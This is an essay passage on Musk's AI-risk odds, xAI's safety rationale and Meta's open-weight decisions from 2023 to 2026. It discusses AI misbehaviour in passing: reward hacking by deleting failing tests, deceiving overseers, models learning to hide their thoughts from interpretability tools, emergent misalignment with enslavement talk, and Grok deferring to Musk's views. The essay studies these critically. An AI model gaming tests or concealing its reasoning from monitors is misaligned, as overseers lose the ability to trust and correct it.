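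Musk's odds haven't risen and fallen with xAI's fortunes either. When he spoke in Riyadh, the company was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $40 billion, up from $24 billion earlier that year. His warning may have worried investors, or it may have helped by making AI seem powerful and important. In September 2026 he told 央视财经 that Grok 4.7 was behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and that he expected to catch up with the leaders sometime in 2027. His odds then were at the low end of his earlier range.

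Musk gave both of his 10% answers in interviews where he had robots to promote. He gave the first while speaking to Tesla fans and the second on Chinese television, where he forecast at least a billion humanoid robots within ten years. But he still gave the full range in Riyadh, where he also promoted robots and predicted that they would outnumber people by 2040.

The audience makes more difference to his emphasis. He began with the 20% when a senator asked him about killer robots, and with the "awesome" 80% or 90% when he addressed Tesla fans, although these are nearly the same forecast. Diamandis is a useful test because he is a committed optimist who has hosted Musk more than once. In January 2026 Musk told him that he was "increasingly thinking that you are right", and that he had written a cheerful post about AI by imagining what Diamandis would say. But Musk had given his 10% to 20%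 odds of AI ending humanity at Diamandis's summit in 2024, so a friendly audience doesn't always keep him from mentioning the danger.

His attitude to the risk has changed more than his estimate. In July 2025 he said he would like to be there to see AI's effects even if they turned out badly for humanity (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). He told the podcaster Katie Miller that he had had AI nightmares many days in a row and would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could, according to a transcript from The Singju Post. In July 2026 he told Minton Beddoes that people probably shouldn't press a stop button even if there were one, and that his philosophy was to enjoy the ride. He could hold both views, since slowing AI is different from stopping it, but the Minton Beddoes interview sounds much less like a warning. When he listed what could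 derail an age of abundance, his example was nuclear war.

### What can be checked

A forecast is easier to assess if it names an event and a date. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, reports a forecast that names both, with a deadline of ten years. Even so, survival until 2036 would be very weak evidence against it, because survival is only about 1.1 times as likely with no risk as with a 10% risk. Naming the event and date mainly helps people compare the forecast with others and notice when the forecaster changes it.

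Estimates depend on how the question describes the catastrophe. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 10% for the question that gave people's inability to control AI as the cause, although a disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than the same disaster from any cause. Different respondents answered the two questions, so the medians don't show that any individual was inconsistent. Musk's range is above the usual answer but not eccentric, because between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least 10%.

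Musk puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% to 20%, but he also told Minton Beddoes that people were unlikely to be in control in ten years. In February 2026, in Patel's interview *Elon Musk*, he said it would be foolish to assume that people could keep control of AI with a million times their intelligence. Patel suggested that this made him a doomer "in some sense", and Musk said he was just being realistic. Suppose he puts the chance of losing control at 90%, an invented number, and thinks disaster can happen only if people lose it. His 10% to 20% then means that 11% to 22% of the futures in which people lose control end in disaster. In the rest, AI that nobody can overrule treats people well. His optimism therefore rests on giving AI the right values, which is part of his case for building xAI.

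Company leaders who give similar odds of catastrophe can have different policies on open weights. Axios lists Dario Amodei's estimate as 10% to 25%, and Anthropic, where he is chief executive, keeps its models closed.

Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10% to 20% chance of blowing up. He answered, "Yes, but you can't do anything about it," though the "yes" may not have meant that he would get in. He had already told her that he could not stop AI even if he wanted to. But in the same interview he said that founding OpenAI had unintentionally accelerated AI. If so, one person's decisions can at least speed up its development.

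He does support some modest precautions. According to Fortune, he suggested to The Economist that the leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security. In October he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that companies should let competitors test each new model for a week before release, to find out, for example, whether it could help someone build a nuclear weapon. He was thinking of raising this with Anthropic. In the Chinese version of the interview, TMTPost's *马斯克最新访谈*, he said his relations with OpenAI's Sam Altman were so bad that they could not talk.

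## Musk's reasons for building xAI and his plan for safe AI

Musk launched xAI on 12 July 2023 and explained his reasons that day in an online discussion with two members of Congress. According to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*, he said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he had decided to "grow an AI in a good way". Eight months later, he first put the odds of AI ending humanity at 10% to 20%.

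In March Musk had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. Reid Hoffman, who had sat on OpenAI's board and co-founded a competitor, Inflection AI, told Fortune (2023) that he looked "a little bit askance" at this. Signing the letter and starting xAI are compatible, since someone can want everybody to stop and still join in if nobody does. xAI also had no product yet, let alone one stronger than GPT-4. But Nevada records show that Musk incorporated the company about two weeks before the letter came out, so he had not waited to see whether the pause would happen.

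### Spectator or participant

Two days after the launch, Musk and his 11 colleagues gave a public talk (automatic transcript published by Readwise). He said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as smart as a person, was going to happen, so he could "either be a spectator or a participant". Spectators could do little about the outcome, he said, but by taking part he could build an alternative that he hoped would be better than Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Microsoft. He also wanted to stop one company from dominating. McBride and Metz (2023) reported in *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’* that his colleague Kyle Kosic called monopolisation by a couple of entities the biggest danger of AI.

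Musk had acted on this argument once before. He told the audience that after Google bought DeepMind, it had perhaps three-quarters of the world's AI talent, and that Google's co-founder Larry Page did not take safety seriously enough. Musk helped start OpenAI as an open-source nonprofit to counterbalance Google. By 2023 he considered OpenAI closed and "voracious for profit", and said he hoped xAI would not turn out even worse. He has since said that founding OpenAI accelerated AI. That is a poor result for the first attempt, although Google without a competitor might have been worse. Musk can also point out that he controls xAI, whereas he left OpenAI's board in 2018.

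He probably underrates what a spectator can do. In the same talk he took credit for a White House meeting on AI, and said he had urged senior Chinese officials to regulate the technology and believed they had taken it to heart. He did both without an AI product to sell. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* quotes Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who says people can call for an international ban on superintelligence, though he admits that a ban is not the default outcome. Campaigning for one is a third choice, and few people could draw more attention to it than Musk.

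### When joining lowers the risk

Joining helps only if xAI lowers the total risk by more than the added competition raises it. Suppose that one company will build the first AI capable of causing a catastrophe. Let *R* be the risk if an existing company builds it and *s* the risk if xAI does. Let *p* be the chance that xAI gets there first, and *h* the change in the other companies' risk because xAI is in the race. Without xAI the total risk is *R*. With xAI it is

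*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × (*R* + *h*).

In the table *R* is 20%, and all the numbers are invented.

| Chance that xAI is first | Risk if xAI is first | Change in the others' risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10% | +1 point | 19.4% |
| 15% | 10% | +2 points | 20.2% |
| 5% | 10% | +1 point | 20.5% |
| 15% | 20% | +1 point | 20.9% |
| 5% | 10% | −1 point | 18.6% |

In the first row, xAI is twice as safe as its rivals and has a fair chance of winning, but its joining the race reduces the risk by less than one percentage point. If its presence makes the others slightly hastier, as in the second row, the benefit disappears. The break-even point is about 1.8 points of added risk. When xAI is no safer than the others, any haste it causes increases the risk. The company in the last row will probably lose the race, but it publishes safety methods that its rivals adopt. It reduces the risk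 more than the company in the first row.

There is evidence about some of these quantities. By Musk's own account, Grok was still behind the leaders in September 2026, which suggests a low *p*. A low *p* may also mean a low *h*, since a company that is behind gives the leaders less reason to hurry. Outsiders could estimate *s* by running the same safety tests on Grok and its competitors. It is hardest to measure *h*, but emails or testimony showing that a rival shortened its testing to beat a Grok launch would count heavily against Musk. xAI itself moved fast. At the launch of Grok 4, its co-founder Jimmy Ba remarked that a year earlier the company did not even have Grok 2, according to Fortune (2025).

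In May 2026, Stratechery discussed a deal between xAI and Anthropic and advised Musk to do more to serve other AI companies. If xAI helps a rival develop AI faster, its overall effect on AI safety depends partly on how careful that rival is.

Musk also expected xAI to be safer because it was private. In 2023 he said this left it freer than Alphabet and Microsoft, which faced the pressures of public companies. In an interview that May, he had also objected to companies profiting from AI (Pastis, 2023, *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*). SpaceX has since absorbed xAI, and by May 2026 Stratechery was analysing SpaceX's public share sale. Musk now calls the AI laboratories "revenue maximizing corporations". When Patel and his co-host John Collison asked about xAI's own business, he said that its chips "don't pay for themselves".

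### Why a curious AI would keep people around

Musk also claims his AI would be safer because he would give it the goal of understanding the universe. He argues that this goal requires it to be curious and to seek the truth, since it can't understand the universe if its beliefs are false. He expects a curious AI to preserve humanity because it will find a universe with people in it more interesting than one without them. He says its developer must never force it to lie, because that could make it dangerous.

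Musk described a "maximum truth-seeking AI" to Fox News in April 2023, as Dezeen reported, and has kept to the idea since. In August 2024 he told Lex Fridman that "adherence to truth" was the most important thing, according to Musk Wiki's *Lex Fridman #438 (2024)*. On Moonshots with Peter Diamandis in January 2026, he said he also wanted AI to have a sense of beauty.

Musk has compared humanity with the rest of the solar system since the launch. He loves Mars, but he told Patel that it is "kind of boring" because it has a bunch of rocks. Patel objected that an AI could turn the matter that makes up people into something else, perhaps something more interesting, so its choice would not be between people and rocks. Musk answered that most of the galaxy's colonists would be robots anyway. He said that wiping out humanity would add only a tiny number of similar robots and would destroy the information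 that people carry.

This argument is better than the one about rocks, because it requires only that keeping people alive takes few resources. But an AI can build robots that differ from one another, as Mowshowitz points out. It could also keep most of the information with far fewer than eight billion people, or with good records. And it could be curious about how humanity will develop even if people were not happy or free. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, recalls a 1967 short story in which a computer kills everyone except five people, whom it tortures for entertainment.

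Patel pointed out that people try to understand the universe but have not helped chimpanzees to spread. Musk replied that people have set aside protected areas for chimpanzees and have chosen not to exterminate them. That is true, but chimpanzees are endangered in the wild, and medical researchers who were curious about hepatitis deliberately infected captive ones with it. The people who protect chimpanzees mostly do so because they care about them. Curiosity may lead an AI to pay attention to humanity, but the AI would need another motive to treat people kindly.

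In August 2024, Musk suggested a different use for people, as "a source of will", according to Musk Wiki. This reason fits badly with his plan to build an AI that wants to understand the universe, because such an AI would already have a will of its own.

Musk himself seems to sense the gap. In 2023 he rejected programming morality into an AI because someone would have to choose whose morality to use, and because a programmed morality could flip into its opposite. He said truth could not be flipped this way, since there is no such thing as "not physics". Although the laws of physics can't be reversed, a developer who can train a model by rewarding true answers can reward false ones the same way. By February 2026 Musk was telling Patel that he would remind Grok not to forget "to expand human consciousness". That instruction concerns what Grok should value, as does a sense of beauty. He had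 also posted that Grok should have a moral constitution.

Musk told Patel that his predictions about AI were only probabilities and that trying was better than not trying. But because he expects humans to lose control of AI, his plan has no other safeguard if curiosity does not lead AI to care about people.

### Whether lying makes an AI dangerous

Musk's example, like LeCun's, is HAL from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to take the astronauts to a monolith and to keep them from knowing about it, so it concludes that it should deliver them dead. Musk draws the lesson that nobody should make an AI lie. Mowshowitz thinks the story is about a machine that follows its instructions literally when its makers wanted something else. On that reading, an honest HAL with a badly written goal would still be dangerous.

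Experiments give Musk's worry some support, because they show that training a model to deceive people in one area can damage its behaviour elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions, sometimes saying that AI should enslave people. This effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. OpenAI researchers later produced similar effects by training models to give wrong advice on subjects such as health and car maintenance.

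But Musk's main target is political correctness. A model can be tactful or decline to answer without saying anything false, and these experiments don't show that tact makes a model dangerous. His rule also doesn't protect against misuse, because a truthful answer to a terrorist who asks how to grow a pathogen would be harmful.

### Checking that Grok seeks the truth

Musk uses "truth-seeking" to mean both that Grok's beliefs match reality and that Grok says what it believes. These need different tests, because a model can honestly state a false belief. For example, Musk pointed out in the launch talk that a model trained on what most people once wrote would say that the sun goes round the Earth.

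One of Musk's colleagues said xAI would begin with mathematics, where a computer can verify a proof, and then try to extend the method to vaguer questions. Musk likes engineering because errors are evident there too; a rocket with a design error blows up. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2023 that xAI wanted to reduce how often Grok was "confidently wrong". Outsiders can measure that by asking Grok how confident it is in each answer and counting how many of its confident answers are wrong.

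Honesty is harder to check. Patel pointed out that a model can earn its reward by cheating, for example by deleting a test its code would fail, and that cheating will be harder to notice as models improve. Musk said, "Reality is the best verifier." Patel answered that the model could obey physics and still deceive the people watching it, and noted that Soviet and Nazi scientists did good physics.

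Reality can't be fooled, but a test checks only part of it. An engine with a hidden flaw that causes a failure once in 1,000 firings has about a 90% chance of passing 100 test firings in a row. A model trying to hide that flaw could count on the engine working normally in most tests.

When pressed for a technical approach, Musk said xAI was working on "debuggers" that trace a mistake or an attempted deception back to its origin in training, down to individual neurons if necessary. He praised Anthropic's work on this. Debuggers are a sensible answer to Patel's objection, but in proposing them Musk concedes that reality is not a sufficient verifier. Mowshowitz suspects that Musk would then train models against what the debugger finds, which could teach them to hide their thoughts from it. When Patel asked what would make xAI expand this research a hundredfold, Musk said the company had several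 hundred people, but not how many of them worked on debuggers. He then explained why he prefers the word "engineer" to "researcher".

### Who decides what is true

In 2023, Musk proposed that the AI answer subjective questions conditionally, by saying what follows from different beliefs. This is a good rule for disputes about values, but many political arguments are about facts, and for those someone has to choose which sources Grok should trust.

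This came up during Musk's November 2023 interview with Fridman, when they asked Grok what Musk had been wrong about. Grok's answer included his 2018 claim that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private, and a lawsuit by a British caver he had insulted, which was described as settled. Musk said that both accounts were wrong and that Grok was drawing too much on the conventional media. He was right about the lawsuit, which he had won. On Tesla, he cited a jury that had cleared him of liability to investors, but the judge in that case had already ruled that the statement was untrue.

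In the same interview, Musk described a better procedure, Community Notes, the fact-checking system on his social network X. It shows a note only if people who have usually disagreed with each other rate it as helpful. Its code and data are public, and Musk said he could not change a note even with a gun to his head. Agreement between opponents doesn't prove a claim, but the procedure keeps the owner from deciding which notes appear. He did not propose anything like it for Grok. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said it had fixed this.

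At the launch, a colleague asked whether the public should have a say in the company if it built human-level AI. Musk said that anyone who could prove they were human, perhaps for a fee of about $10, should get a vote on xAI's future. He did not explain what they would vote on.

### What Musk said about opening Grok

Musk made his clearest podcast statement on open weights on the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2023. Fridman asked about the pros and cons of using open source to prevent one company from dominating AGI. Musk first said that deep intelligence needs a lot of computing power, so nobody could run AGI on a PC in the basement, "at least not yet". When Fridman asked again, Musk said he was "generally in favor of open sourcing", perhaps with a slight delay: "I don't know, six months even."

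He then complained that OpenAI had become closed, which he called "not good karma". When Fridman summed up his position as delayed open source, Musk questioned how much a release gives away. He said that the weights are a giant file of numbers, that there is little code, and that most of the work is in choosing the training data. By that reasoning, releasing only the weights makes a model partly open. Musk called Community Notes 100% open source, which is a much higher standard of openness.

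Musk didn't promise any of this. He didn't say whether the six-month delay would start when xAI released a model or when it replaced that model. A model launched in January and replaced in June would be opened in July under the first reading and in December under the second. He also gave no reason for the delay, which could protect sales or leave time for problems to appear. He named no danger that would make him keep Grok closed, while Zuckerberg set at least a vague safety condition five months later.

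His remark about computing power weakens the arguments both for and against open weights. If few people can run a powerful model, releasing its weights adds less danger but also does less to spread power. Open weights also conflict with his safety plan, because users could retrain Grok's values as easily as its refusals. Someone could take a truthful Grok and, within days, retrain it to produce propaganda.

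Musk told Patel that government might be the biggest danger as AI and robotics develop, since a state could use them to suppress its people. Patel suggested writing down what governments may not do with Musk's products. Musk preferred to rely on constitutional limits, which would not restrain a dictatorship that had downloaded the weights.

### What the plan commits xAI to

Musk's arguments imply four things that outsiders can look for.

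| Commitment | What Musk said | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Serious safety testing | Spending a year to make AGI safe is "probably worthwhile" | Rushed launches, or no published tests for deception and dangerous abilities |
| Published methods | He supports working with outsiders and being "actually open" | xAI keeps its safety research and debugging tools to itself |
| Honest outputs | An AI should say "what it really believes is true" | Hidden instructions that slant answers, or deference to Musk |
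| Open releases | He favours them, perhaps after six months | Grok models that stay closed long after xAI has replaced them |

Musk was most direct about the commitments to honesty and testing. The case for publishing methods comes mainly from the argument for taking part in AI development. A company that is unlikely to build the decisive AI can still make other companies' AI safer, but only if they can see how its own AI works. xAI has a commercial reason to withhold its methods, and Musk told Patel that he would not give away its most sensitive secrets on a podcast.

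Testing and openness can also conflict. If xAI found that a retrained Grok could help someone make a pathogen, the commitment to testing would require keeping the weights private, but the commitment to openness would require publishing them. Musk did not indicate in his answer to Fridman which he would choose.

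## Which models Meta opened and which it kept closed, 2023 to 2026

From July 2023 to April 2025, Meta published the weights of almost every Llama model it finished. Since April 2026 it has kept its best models closed while publishing two weaker ones. The table lists its main language models and the reasons the company or its executives gave, sometimes months later, for opening or closing them.

| Date | Model | Parameters | Licence | Weights | Meta's stated reason |
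|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | 7 to 65 billion | Research only, by application | Restricted, then leaked | To let more researchers study large models |
| 18 July 2023 | Llama 2 | 7, 13 and 70 billion | Free, except for companies with over 700 million monthly users | Open | Outsiders can test and improve it |
| 18 April 2024 | Llama 3 | 8 and 70 billion | Same limit, plus a "built with" label | Open | Developers' feedback will improve it |
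| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | 8, 70 and 405 billion | Same limit; outputs may train other models | Open | To make open models the industry standard |
| September and December 2024 | Llama 3.2 and 3.3 | 1 to 90 billion | Same limit; no EU rights to 3.2's image-reading models | Open | Cheaper models, some small enough for phones |
| 5 April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | 109 and 400 billion | Same limit; no EU rights | Open | Openness drives innovation |
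| Previewed 5 April 2025 | Llama 4 Behemoth | About 2 trillion | None | Never released | Still in training |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Undisclosed | None | Closed | Early training raised biological and other risks (said in June) |
| 9 July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Undisclosed | None | Closed | Presented as a paid product |
| By August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Undisclosed at first | None at first | Closed, with a promise to open | None |
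| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | Apache 2.0 | Open | People can run agents on their own computers |
| 2 September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Undisclosed | None | Undecided at launch | None |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder and Wonder Full | Undisclosed | None | Closed | "Security and performance", in a paraphrase of Wang |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | Muse Model License, with a revenue limit | Open | Freedom to run advanced models anywhere |
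| 9 November 2026 | Muse Ember | Undisclosed | None | Closed | Presented as a low-cost service |

This record shows what Meta did and when, but not why. The last column lists only the reasons Meta stated, and the company may have had others. The dates can rule out some explanations, because a danger that Meta discovered after making a decision can't have caused it.

### The Llama releases and their exceptions

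Even in the Llama years, Meta held some models back. In its Llama 2 research paper, Meta described a version with 34 billion parameters but said it was delaying the release because it had not had enough time to red-team the model (have testers try to provoke harmful behaviour). That version never came out, although Meta soon published a programming model of the same size. In June 2023 Meta withheld Voicebox, which could imitate a voice from a two-second sample, because of the risk of misuse. A year later it published Chameleon, a model that could read and generate images, but only in a version that could not generate them. Zuckerberg had told The Verge two months earlier that image generation was the one ability Meta might not open in an election year.

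These cases are modest evidence that Meta applied the safety condition. It withheld models for reasons related to misuse, and in Chameleon's case it did roughly what Zuckerberg had suggested. But none of the three was Meta's flagship model, so Meta gave up little by withholding them.

Meta was at its most open in July 2024, when it released Llama 3.1. The largest version was the strongest model anyone could download at the time, and the licence let developers use the model's output to train other models, which earlier Llama licences had forbidden.

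Zuckerberg told investors in January 2025 that Llama 3's goal had been to make open source competitive with closed models and that Llama 4's goal was "to lead" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Llama 4 didn't lead, and DeepSeek's strong models were already free to download when Meta opened Scout and Maverick, so the release gave competitors little they lacked. Opening a Llama 4 that led the field would have been a good test of the commercial condition, because Meta would have been giving away a real advantage.

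That spring Meta was still trying to attract developers who wanted to build on open models. Zuckerberg told Stratechery that Meta had created a conference just for them, LlamaCon, because they were a different group from the people who attended its virtual-reality event. Fifteen months later, Meta was selling developers access to a closed model.

### Behemoth and the July 2025 letter

Meta previewed Behemoth alongside the smaller Llama 4 models but never released it. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed it because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Zuckerberg has since said that Meta was "not happy with the trajectory" of Llama 4 (Witman, *A 44-minute call and a memo*, 2026). Zuckerberg called Wang for advice in April 2025, and two days later Wang sent him a memo recommending a small, very skilled team.

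Neither of Zuckerberg's conditions explains what happened to Behemoth. Meta reported no dangerous ability in it and didn't sell access to it, so it is better described as a failed project than as a closed model. The two conditions don't cover the possibility that a model isn't good enough.

In July 2025, The New York Times reported that Wang and other senior members of the new laboratory had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead. Meta responded that its position on open source had not changed. *Muse Wonder* (2026) dates the start of Meta's AI overhaul to fourteen months before October 2026, or about August 2025. Meta's leaders were therefore considering a closed model before they could have seen any worrying results from Muse Spark's training.

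Zuckerberg wrote in his letter *Personal Superintelligence*, published on 30 July 2025, that Meta wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence as widely as possible. But he also wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about "what we choose to open source". He didn't say which concerns, or how Meta would recognise a model that raised them.

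TechCrunch took this as a sign that Meta probably wouldn't open all of its most advanced models. A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company would continue to release leading open models and expected to train a mix of open and closed ones. TechCrunch's interpretation and the spokesperson's statement were both consistent with Zuckerberg's 2024 interview with Patel, in which he declined to promise that Meta would release everything. They fit less well with what he told Patel in April 2025, that Meta built what it wanted and then open-sourced it.

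On an earnings call the same day, Zuckerberg added a commercial reason for closing models to the safety reason in the letter. He said his thinking hadn't changed much, since Meta had always opened some models and not others. But he said some models were becoming so large that few outsiders could use them, and he wondered whether publishing those would mainly help competitors. He also said that models approaching superintelligence would bring a different set of safety concerns.

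The call was a better guide than the letter to what Meta did the following year, but the point about size has not held up. In October 2026 Meta published Muse Spark Open, which has about twice as many parameters as the largest Llama 3.1, and advertised it as a model people could run at home. The remaining commercial worry, that publishing a model might help competitors, fits the later releases better.

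### Why Meta closed Muse Spark

Muse Spark, which Meta launched in April 2026, was the first flagship model since Llama 2 that the company had finished and kept closed. At the launch, Kahn called it a bellwether for Zuckerberg's multibillion-dollar investment in AI. Two months later, Wang gave Bloomberg his most specific explanation for keeping it closed, citing the biological warnings during early training.

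Wang's account would meet the safety condition if the finished model was still dangerous, or if Meta couldn't tell whether it was. Biological risk was the case where Zuckerberg had admitted that wide access might not protect people, so it was a natural reason to stop. But reports that Meta was considering a closed model had appeared the previous July, so the biological warnings can't have been why it first considered one, though they may have settled or strengthened the decision.

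The simplest version of the commercial condition, that Meta closes models only when it leads the field, doesn't explain the closure well either. Zuckerberg's 2024 argument for openness was strongest for a company behind its rivals, and Meta was still behind in the spring of 2026, so by that account it should have opened this model. The hosts of Core Memory wrote that Wang had tried his best in May to convince them that Meta could catch up.

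Meta may have closed Muse Spark because it expected to sell access to its models later. Three months after the launch, it released version 1.1, which Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* describes as a significant upgrade with large gains in coding and computer use. According to AInauten's *Zuckerberg on Meta's AI Push*, Zuckerberg told Bloomberg that developers would pay for access through the Meta Model API, which lets their software send requests to Meta's models. He presented this as Meta's clearest attempt yet to make money from AI. In April 2025, he had expected Meta's paid service for running Llama to stay small.

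A model's weights are worth more to a company that is about to charge for using the model. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights in April, other companies could have retrained it for programming and sold it before Meta's service opened. Meta didn't give this as a reason, so it is an inference, but it assumes only that Meta planned three months ahead.

Meta probably had both commercial and safety motives. The commercial motive more likely came first, because Meta's leaders had discussed a closed model, and Zuckerberg had said he worried about helping competitors, before Muse Spark existed. The safety explanation is more specific, but Wang gave it after the decision.

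### What Meta reopened

On 10 August 2026, Meta announced that it would focus on open-weight models, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). That day it published Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026), and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks. Glimmer is small enough to run on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card, according to Davison's *Meta launches open AI model* (2026), and Meta designed it for agents that work continuously on the user's machine.

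Glimmer's licence, Apache 2.0, is freer than any Llama model's. It is a standard open-source licence that lets anyone, including companies of any size, use, change and sell the software. The Open Source Initiative's complaint about the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences therefore doesn't apply to Glimmer.

Fortune (2026) reported that Meta released Glimmer, a small model trained by distillation from Muse Spark, its larger closed model. Fortune suggested that Meta's renewed interest in open models might be an attempt to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. In the magazine's view, Meta also wanted to reassure investors. Publishing models to win back developers is consistent with the commercial condition, that Meta opens a model when doing so helps Meta.

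Meta released version 1.3 before keeping its promise about version 1.2. Constantin reported on 2 September that Wang ranked 1.3 above every Chinese model then available and, for coding, above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Wang also thought it could compete with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Meta had not decided whether to publish 1.3's weights. If Wang was right about the Chinese models, publishing the weights would have made 1.3 the strongest open model in the world, a more capable model for competitors to copy and criminals to use.

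Meta released the promised weights on 15 October, more than nine weeks after saying they would arrive in a few weeks. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion for each token. A user can run it on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, because the weights take up 816 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, but few households own two such computers.

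Meta's announcement calls the model Muse Spark Open, without a version number. It is almost certainly version 1.2 with additional safety training. Wang had said in August that Meta was preparing to open 1.2, and the preview image on the announcement has "muse-spark-1-2-open-weights" in its file name. Some observers thought the release was a newer model that extra safety training had damaged, because it came out after version 1.3. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, considered version 1.2 much more likely. In that case, the added safety training would have lowered the model's score on the independent Artificial Analysis index by only one point.

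Lambert ranked Muse Spark Open as easily the best American open model, close to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but behind two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which had been available since July and August. By opening 1.2, Meta therefore gave people a better American model to download, but they could already download more capable Chinese ones.

The October release fits both conditions. If people could already download stronger models, it added little danger and gave competitors little. Meta's policy had also moved far since July 2024, when it published the strongest open model available. Listeners who remembered only the safety condition could say that Meta sensibly waited until others had published something as capable, while those who remembered the commercial condition could say that it waited until the model was no longer its best product.

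### A licence that safety does not explain

Muse Spark Open's licence helps distinguish between the two explanations. Lambert lists four restrictions. Products that use the model must display "Built with Muse", users must follow Meta's acceptable use rules, and businesses with more than $20 million in monthly revenue need a separate agreement to deploy it in products. The terms also cover the model's output and any models derived from it, so it is legally uncertain whether developers can train other models on that output. Companies may use the model freely for internal research and applications.

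The revenue limit affects many more companies than Llama's limit did. It comes to $240 million a year, which many ordinary software companies earn, whereas only a few companies have 700 million monthly users. Lambert explains that other open-model developers are adopting similar limits so they can negotiate a share of the revenue when hosting companies sell access to their models. Zuckerberg told Patel in 2024 that he hoped for the same kind of income from Llama.

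A revenue limit does almost nothing for safety. A criminal gang is unlikely to report revenue of $20 million a month to Meta, and a licence won't stop someone who wants to grow a pathogen. The acceptable-use rules have a safety purpose, but Meta could have kept those and dropped the revenue limit. The licence is therefore fairly clear evidence that commercial considerations shaped the release, although it doesn't show why Meta had closed Muse Spark.

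The limits may not bring in much money. Lambert expects many developers to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. He notes that hardly anyone complied with the similar labelling rule for Llama. He also thinks the unusual licence is an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win developers back.

Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, suggests another motive. He writes that Meta's decision aligns with an exemption in the European Union's AI Act, which frees open-source models from some documentation requirements. The exemption could partly explain Glimmer, which has a true open-source licence, but it explains Muse Spark Open poorly. Constantin points out that it covers only genuinely open-source models and excludes those that the law classes as a systemic risk. Muse Spark Open would have trouble meeting the first condition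 because its licence has a revenue limit, and it might fail the second because of its size.

### Muse Wonder and the rule for the best models

Three days before it opened the older model, Meta released two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and kept both closed. Lambert placed them behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and roughly level with the best models from OpenAI and Google. The commercial condition would matter most when Meta had models at the frontier, as it now did.

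Around this time, Wang told Bloomberg that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, but wants to continue offering good open alternatives. Kitson paraphrases this and credits the article to Business AM, so Wang's exact words may have been different. "Security" could mean preventing misuse or protecting Meta's own methods. "Performance" is even less clear. Wang may have meant that the model runs better on Meta's systems than on other people's computers, or that Meta wanted to keep its lead.

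Whatever Wang meant, his rule differs from the safety condition, which depends on what a model can do. His rule applies to Meta's best models at the time, so it would keep a leading model closed even if it passed every safety test. It also allows Meta to open that model once a better one has replaced it, even if the older model is no less dangerous than before.

Wang expected developers in China to adopt the older model, Muse Spark Open, and considered that a good thing, according to Kitson. He also predicted that open-source AI would dominate and said its centre of gravity should stay in the United States. If the security concern was about foreign access, it evidently applied only to the newest models.

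Zuckerberg and Wang discussed Muse Wonder on the day of its release with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. The podcast episode, *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), lists a chapter called "Why the model is the product", starting seven and a half minutes in. The chapter title is the podcast's wording, but it resembles Zuckerberg's 2024 remark about a model that becomes the product.

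Shortly before that chapter, Zuckerberg discussed why Meta would build such models at all. He said that superintelligence would help Meta run the company and that its products needed a particular mix of skills. Meta trained its models from start to finish to be good personal agents and put extra effort into images and video. In his favourite test, an agent watched him practise mixed martial arts and had to process the footage and give advice within the one-minute break between rounds.

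These reasons for building a model also show why its weights had become more valuable to competitors, though none of them requires Meta to keep the model closed. A rival with Muse Wonder's weights could build a personal agent with the same skills Meta had trained for its own, but it would lack Meta's users and their data.

Meta was now charging customers for better models, which supports the same conclusion. According to Meta, the standard version of Muse Wonder is available through its API, but developers can get Wonder Full only by subscribing to Muse Code, Meta's programming tool. Meta also planned to give Muse Wonder to paying subscribers of the Muse app first. Restricting Wonder Full to Muse Code adds little safety beyond what Meta could get by monitoring API customers, though Meta may have restricted it because it was short of computing power.

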